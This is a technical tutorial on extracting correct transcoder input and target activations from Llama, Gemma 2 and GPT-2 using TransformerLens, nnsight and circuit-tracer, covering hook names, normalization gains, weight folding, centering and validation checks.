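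In OLMo 2, the TransformerLens names change meaning. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* maps `ln2` to `post_feedforward_layernorm`, the normalization after the MLP. So `ln2.hook_in` is the raw MLP output, `ln2.hook_out` is the MLP contribution, and the transcoder's input is `mlp.hook_in`. The default alias for `hook_resid_mid` would return the raw MLP output unless the OLMo 2 code overrides it.

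Gemma 2's second normalization causes a similar problem for targets. In MaxText, the variable `mlp_lnx` first holds the MLP's raw output and then the normalized output, which the model adds to the stream. A hook on the MLP module captures the raw output. In nnsight, a researcher who wants the value added to the stream has to read the output of `post_feedforward_layernorm` instead.

On the bridge, the default alias for `hook_mlp_out` is `mlp.hook_out`, which would be the raw output on Gemma 2 as well. Individual architectures can override the default. TransformerLens' documentation gives an example for attention, in which `hook_attn_out` points to `ln1_post.hook_out`, the output of the normalization after attention. Gemma 2 needs the same treatment for its MLP, and a researcher can find out whether the installed version provides it by comparing two vectors:

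```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
gemma = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "google/gemma-2-2b", device="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)
gemma.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)   # old names, raw weights
_, cache = gemma.run_with_cache("The war lasted from 1737 to 17")

added = cache["blocks.6.hook_out"] - cache["blocks.6.ln2.hook_in"]
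print((cache["blocks.6.hook_mlp_out"] - added).norm() / added.norm())
```

The variable `added` is the change in the stream across the MLP, which is the contribution by definition. If the printed number is close to zero, `hook_mlp_out` returns the contribution. If it is large, the alias still points to the raw output, and `added` can be the training target instead. A Gemma Scope transcoder predicts the contribution, so this test matters to anyone who loads one under the old name.

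### Code for one pair

The following code collects a transcoder input and target for layer 6 of Llama 3.2 1B. It also saves the residual stream before and after the MLP, for checking the pair later.

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
bridge = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B", device="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)
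tokens = bridge.to_tokens("The war lasted from 1737 to 17")

b = "blocks.6."
names = [b + "ln2.hook_in", b + "mlp.hook_in", b + "mlp.hook_out", b + "hook_out"]
_, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(tokens, names_filter=lambda n: n in names)
x, u, y, x_next = (cache[n] for n in names)
```

Here `u` is the normalized input and `y` is the target. On Llama, `y` is both the raw output and the contribution. A transcoder that reads the residual input would take `x` instead of `u`. The `names_filter` argument keeps TransformerLens from storing all the other vectors in the model.

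In nnsight, the same four vectors come from the original modules:

```python
from nnsight import LanguageModel

model = LanguageModel(
    "meta-llama/Llama-3.2-1B", device_map="cpu", dtype=torch.float32)
block, following = model.model.layers[6], model.model.layers[7]

with model.trace(tokens):
    x2 = block.post_attention_layernorm.input.save()
    u2 = block.mlp.input.save()
    y2 = block.mlp.output.save()
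    x2_next = following.input.save()
```

Recent nnsight versions execute these requests during the forward pass, so the lines should follow the order the model runs its modules. Requesting the MLP's output before its input can raise an error. The last line reads the next block's input because a block's output is a bare tensor in some versions of Hugging Face Transformers and a tuple in others.

The nnsight code reuses `tokens` from the TransformerLens code so that both libraries give the model the same input. By default, `HookedTransformer` adds a start-of-text token to the front of any string, even for models trained without one, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. Hugging Face tokenizers do this only for some models. If each library tokenized the string itself, there would be a real risk with GPT-2 that the positions would be off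 by one and every later vector would differ because the inputs were different.

Attached functions can also change the data they are meant to record. In TransformerLens, if a function returns a tensor, that tensor replaces the vector in the running model. A function that returns nothing leaves the vector unchanged unless it modifies the vector in place, for example by rescaling it before storing it. Functions attached with `add_hook` stay in place for later runs until someone removes them, whereas `run_with_hooks` removes its own after the run.

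### Before or after the gain

Many transcoder configurations use `ln2.hook_normalized`, including the OpenMOSS example, which pairs it with `hook_mlp_out`. The value at `ln2.hook_normalized` has included the gain in some versions but not in others.

In November 2024, the LayerNorm code divided by the standard deviation, multiplied by the gain and added the bias before recording `hook_normalized` (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/ 93%*, 2024). By June 2026, it recorded `hook_normalized` straight after the division, before applying the gain and bias (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm.py*, 2026). A comment above the hook still describes it as being on the LayerNorm's output, which was true of the old code. The RMSNorm code also records the vector before applying the gain (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/rms_norm.py*,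 2026).

For example, LayerNorm centers the residual input (3, −1, 1, 5) and divides it by its standard deviation to get (0.45, −1.34, −0.45, 1.34). If the gain is (2, 1, 1, 1) and the bias is (0, 0, 0, 1), applying them gives (0.89, −1.34, −0.45, 2.34), which the MLP receives in both versions of the code. The 2024 code would have recorded this vector, while the 2026 code records the one before the gain and bias are applied.

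Most users of the old class never noticed the change, because `HookedTransformer` folded the gain and bias into the next weights by default. It then used a simpler normalization that only centers and rescales its input (TransformerLens, *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/layer_norm_pre.py*, 2026). Since this normalization has no gain or bias, the hook's position makes no difference. The change affects people who loaded a LayerNorm model with its original weights, trained a transcoder on `ln2.hook_normalized`, and later upgraded.

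The bridge needs separate care. TransformerLens' page on the model structure lists `ln2.hook_normalized` as an old name of `ln2.hook_out`, which comes after the gain. It lists `ln2.hook_scale` as an old name of the same hook, though, and in the old class `hook_scale` is the divisor, a single number per token. Those two entries can't both keep their old meanings, so the list is poor evidence about either. For the vector that the MLP receives, `mlp.hook_in` avoids the question. For the vector before the gain, a researcher can compute it from the residual input in one line, which also works in nnsight:

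```python
v = x / (x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True) + eps).sqrt()   # RMSNorm, no gain
```

The constant `eps` is in the model's configuration. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of `x` first. The square root in this line is also the divisor in an edge weight, so it is worth storing.

### Folding for Gemma Scope

Lieberum and colleagues' loading code for their Gemma 2 transcoders sets TransformerLens to fold the gain and leave the weights uncentered. According to the migration guide, the bridge in version 3 loads the original weights, without folding, unless the user requests processing. A script that relied on the old default and switches to the bridge without any other change will feed these transcoders a different vector.

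For example, with the gain (2, 1), the transcoder expects (1.4, 0.2), but `mlp.hook_in` in the unprocessed model returns (2.8, 0.2). A feature with the encoder vector (1, 0) and a bias of −1 then has the value 1.8 instead of 0.4. The same mistake can switch off other features or switch on ones that should be inactive. It also alters every edge computed from these vectors.

The equivalent of the old loading code on the bridge is:

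```python
gemma = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("google/gemma-2-2b", dtype=torch.float32)
gemma.enable_compatibility_mode(
    fold_ln=True,
    center_writing_weights=False,
    center_unembed=False,
)
```

After this, `mlp.hook_in` should return the vector without the gain. The last option centers the matrix that turns the final residual stream into a score for each possible next token. This shifts all the scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the probabilities in most models. Gemma 2 squashes the scores with a nonlinear function before computing probabilities, so the shift would change them.

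`enable_compatibility_mode` changes the weights in place, and the only way to get the original weights back is to reload the model. TransformerLens' page on the mode warns against calling it twice, which is easy to do by rerunning a notebook cell.

Another mistake is easy to make when folding by hand on Gemma, because its RMSNorm multiplies by 1 plus the stored weight, according to the documentation of vLLM, a library for running language models. A gain of (2, 1) is therefore stored as (1, 0). Folding in the stored weight itself would multiply (1.4, 0.2) by (1, 0) and give (1.4, 0), which deletes the second coordinate. After correct folding, the stored weight must be set to 0. Setting it to 1, as one would for Llama, doubles every coordinate.

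A researcher can also leave the model alone and convert the transcoder. If an encoder vector $e$ expects the vector $v$ before the gain, but the software supplies $u = g \odot v$, then

$$e \cdot v = (e \oslash g)\cdot u$$

where $\oslash$ means division coordinate by coordinate. For the feature above, the encoder vector (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0), and its dot product with (2.8, 0.2) is 1.4, as it should be. A skip transcoder needs the same division in the columns of its linear term, and a LayerNorm model needs its bias subtracted from $u$ first. The conversion breaks down if a coordinate of the gain is close to zero, because dividing by it magnifies rounding errors.

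Even with the right formula, two implementations can give slightly different results in 16-bit precision. TransformerLens' own RMSNorm normalizes in 32-bit precision, rounds, and then multiplies by the gain. Gemma's RMSNorm multiplies by the gain first and rounds once at the end, according to vLLM's notes. The bridge runs the Hugging Face code, so it should avoid this discrepancy, which is far too small to explain poor transcoder reconstruction.

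### What centering does to stored vectors

`HookedTransformer` also centered the writing weights by default, which gives everything in the residual stream a mean of zero. Folding and centering change different vectors, so which one matters depends on the hook points:

| Processing, in a LayerNorm model | Residual input | Normalized input | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding the gain and bias | unchanged | loses the gain and bias | unchanged |
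| Centering the writing weights | loses its mean | unchanged | loses its mean |

Suppose a GPT-2 transcoder learned to predict the raw output (1, 7) from the original weights. With centered weights, the MLP returns (−3, 3). A perfect prediction of the old target is now off by (4, 4), a squared error equal to 178 percent of the new target's squared length. In a real model with hundreds of coordinates, the mean is usually a much smaller part of the vector, but the transcoder still looks worse than it is. The next LayerNorm removes the extra mean, so it doesn't affect the language model's predictions. Subtracting the mean from the transcoder's prediction before computing the error fixes this.

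Centering matters more when the transcoder reads the residual stream. For example, a feature trained on uncentered streams, with encoder vector (1, 0) and bias −5, has a value of 2 on the stream (7, 1). The centered model supplies (3, −3) instead, which switches the feature off. The centered vector doesn't contain the mean, so the only fix is to load the original weights and record the data again. If the transcoder was trained on centered streams but receives uncentered ones, subtracting the mean from each input is enough.

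With RMSNorm, centering would change the model. The stream (7, 1) normalizes to (1.4, 0.2), but the centered stream (3, −3) normalizes to (1, −1). TransformerLens' compatibility mode centers the writing weights by default, so for Llama, Qwen or Gemma it is safest to pass `center_writing_weights=False`.

A file of stored activations doesn't show whether the model that produced it had folded or centered weights. Anyone who saves input-target pairs for later training should also save the library version, the processing options and both hook names.

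### Configuration files in circuit-tracer

In circuit-tracer, two lines of the configuration file set the hook points. For example, one configuration for per-layer transcoders on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct sets `feature_input_hook` to `mlp.hook_in` and `feature_output_hook` to `mlp.hook_out`. The names are relative to a block, so the same two settings apply to every layer. On Llama, they select the vector that the MLP receives and the contribution it makes to the residual stream. In a configuration for Gemma 2, `mlp.hook_out` would select the MLP's raw output instead of its contribution.

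For the Gemma Scope transcoders, the suitable hooks are `ln2.hook_normalized` for the input and `hook_mlp_out` for the output. On a current `HookedTransformer`, `ln2.hook_normalized` returns the RMS-normalized vector without the gain whether or not the weights are folded, while `mlp.hook_in` does so only if they are folded. `ln2.hook_normalized` is therefore the safer choice for any transcoder trained on inputs without the gain. For a transcoder trained on inputs with the gain, `mlp.hook_in` works only if the weights are not folded.

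The configuration is also the best place to check which hook points a published transcoder uses. mntss's *gemma-scope-transcoders* provides the Gemma Scope set in circuit-tracer's format, with a `config.yaml` next to the features. Neuronpedia's page for the Gemma 2 cross-layer transcoders shows only the label "Resid Mid", but the input hook in the config file supplied with a set's weights determines what circuit-tracer feeds to the encoder. A transcoder would still load with the wrong input hook, so the file is strong evidence but not proof of the hook used in training.

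A user selects the transcoders and the backend when loading the model:

```python
from circuit_tracer import ReplacementModel

model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained("google/gemma-2-2b", "gemma")
model = ReplacementModel.from_pretrained(
    "google/gemma-3-4b-pt", "gemma-3", backend="nnsight")
```

By default, circuit-tracer uses TransformerLens's old `HookedTransformer` class as its backend, so that class's hook names and rules about the gain apply even if the user works with the bridge elsewhere. Larson intends to remove the class in the next major version of TransformerLens, so circuit-tracer will eventually have to change or stay on an older TransformerLens version. The Gemma 3 transcoders need the nnsight backend, which Hanna and colleagues describe as experimental, slower and less memory-efficient. This backend has no TransformerLens hook points, so circuit-tracer has to translate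 the hook names into module inputs and outputs. On a model with normalizations in unusual places, that translation is worth checking as carefully as the names.

### Checking a pair before using it

A few lines of code catch most of these mistakes. They use the Llama vectors collected above:

```python
def rel(a, b):
    return ((a - b).norm() / b.norm()).item()

print(rel(bridge.blocks[6].mlp(u), y))    # does the MLP turn u into y?
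print(rel(y, x_next - x))                 # is y what the model adds?
print(u.pow(2).mean(-1).sqrt())           # root mean square of each input
```

The first line reruns the MLP on the stored input. For a correct pair on Llama, the result should match the stored target up to rounding. It won't match if `u` is the residual input or lacks a gain that the model still applies, or if the stored input and target come from different layers or tokens.

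The rerun needs adapting when the transcoder's input and target are not the MLP's own input and output. The correct pair for a Gemma Scope transcoder fails the unmodified test because its target comes after the second normalization, so the researcher has to apply that normalization to the rerun's output before comparing. If the model's weights are unfolded, the researcher also has to multiply the stored input by the gain of the normalization before the MLP. For a transcoder on the residual input, the rerun should start with that normalization.

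The second line compares the target with the difference between the residual stream after the block and the residual input. A target of all zeros has an error of 100 percent on this test. If we instead added the target to the residual input and compared the sum with the stream after the block, even a target of all zeros would seem nearly right, because the contribution's norm is usually much smaller than the stream's.

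The subtraction requires 32-bit precision because the 16-bit format bfloat16 can round a number by up to about 0.4 percent. If a coordinate of the stream is ten times as large as the same coordinate of the contribution, the rounding error can be up to about 4 percent of the contribution, enough to make a correct target look suspicious.

On Gemma 2, the test distinguishes the MLP's raw output from what it adds to the residual stream. On Pythia, the test also requires subtracting the attention output from the difference.

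The root mean squares printed by the third line help identify an unlabeled input. If they are all 1, the vector comes after normalization and before the gain, or after a folded gain. For Gemma 2 2B, that means a length of 48. A vector of length 1 would be far too short for these transcoders, although a comment in TransformerLens' code mentions a "unit hypersphere". If the values are moderately uneven, the vector probably still includes the gain. The example (2.8, 0.2) has a root mean square of 1.98, while an input that is (0.2, 1.4) before the same gain has one of 1.03 after it. Values that grow from layer to layer, with a very large one on the first token, suggest the residual input. A mean of zero on every token points to LayerNorm or centered weights.

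These tests confirm that the pair matches the language model. They can't show that it matches what the transcoder learned, so the last check is to run the transcoder itself:

```python
def unexplained(y, y_hat):
    y, y_hat = y[:, 1:], y_hat[:, 1:]         # leave out the first token
    mean = y.mean((0, 1), keepdim=True)
    return ((y - y_hat) ** 2).sum() / ((y - mean) ** 2).sum()
```

The function returns the share of the target's variance that the transcoder fails to explain. A value of 1 means the transcoder does no better than always predicting the average target, and a value well above 1 almost certainly means a wrong hook, a missing gain or a missing scale factor. A few thousand tokens of ordinary text are enough for this check, but a single short prompt is too little because the average target would depend on a handful of words.

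If the documentation doesn't specify the hook points, the researcher can compute this error for each possible combination of input and target. Gemma 2 has three candidate inputs (the residual input and the normalized input before and after the gain) and two candidate targets, so this takes six runs. If two inputs give nearly the same error, the gain may be nearly the same in every coordinate, or the transcoder may be poor. The published reconstruction error, if there is one, helps to distinguish these cases.

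A scale factor can make all six runs inaccurate if the published weights don't account for the constants that rescaled the training data. If the predictions point in roughly the right direction but their lengths are off by about the same factor on every token, the output constant is probably missing. A missing input constant is harder to recognize because it also changes which features pass their thresholds. Dividing the inputs by the constant from the training configuration and rerunning the test will show whether that was the cause.

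Once the error is low, the prediction has to go back into the model at the point where the target came from. With TransformerLens this takes one call, here for the Llama pair, where `y_hat` is the transcoder's output on `u`:

```python
logits = bridge.run_with_hooks(
    tokens, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.6.mlp.hook_out", lambda act, hook: y_hat)])
```

Running this first with `y` in place of `y_hat` is a useful control. It replaces the MLP's output with an exact copy of itself, so the model's next-token scores should not change. On Gemma 2, inserting the contribution at `mlp.hook_out` instead would change the scores, because the model would normalize it a second time.
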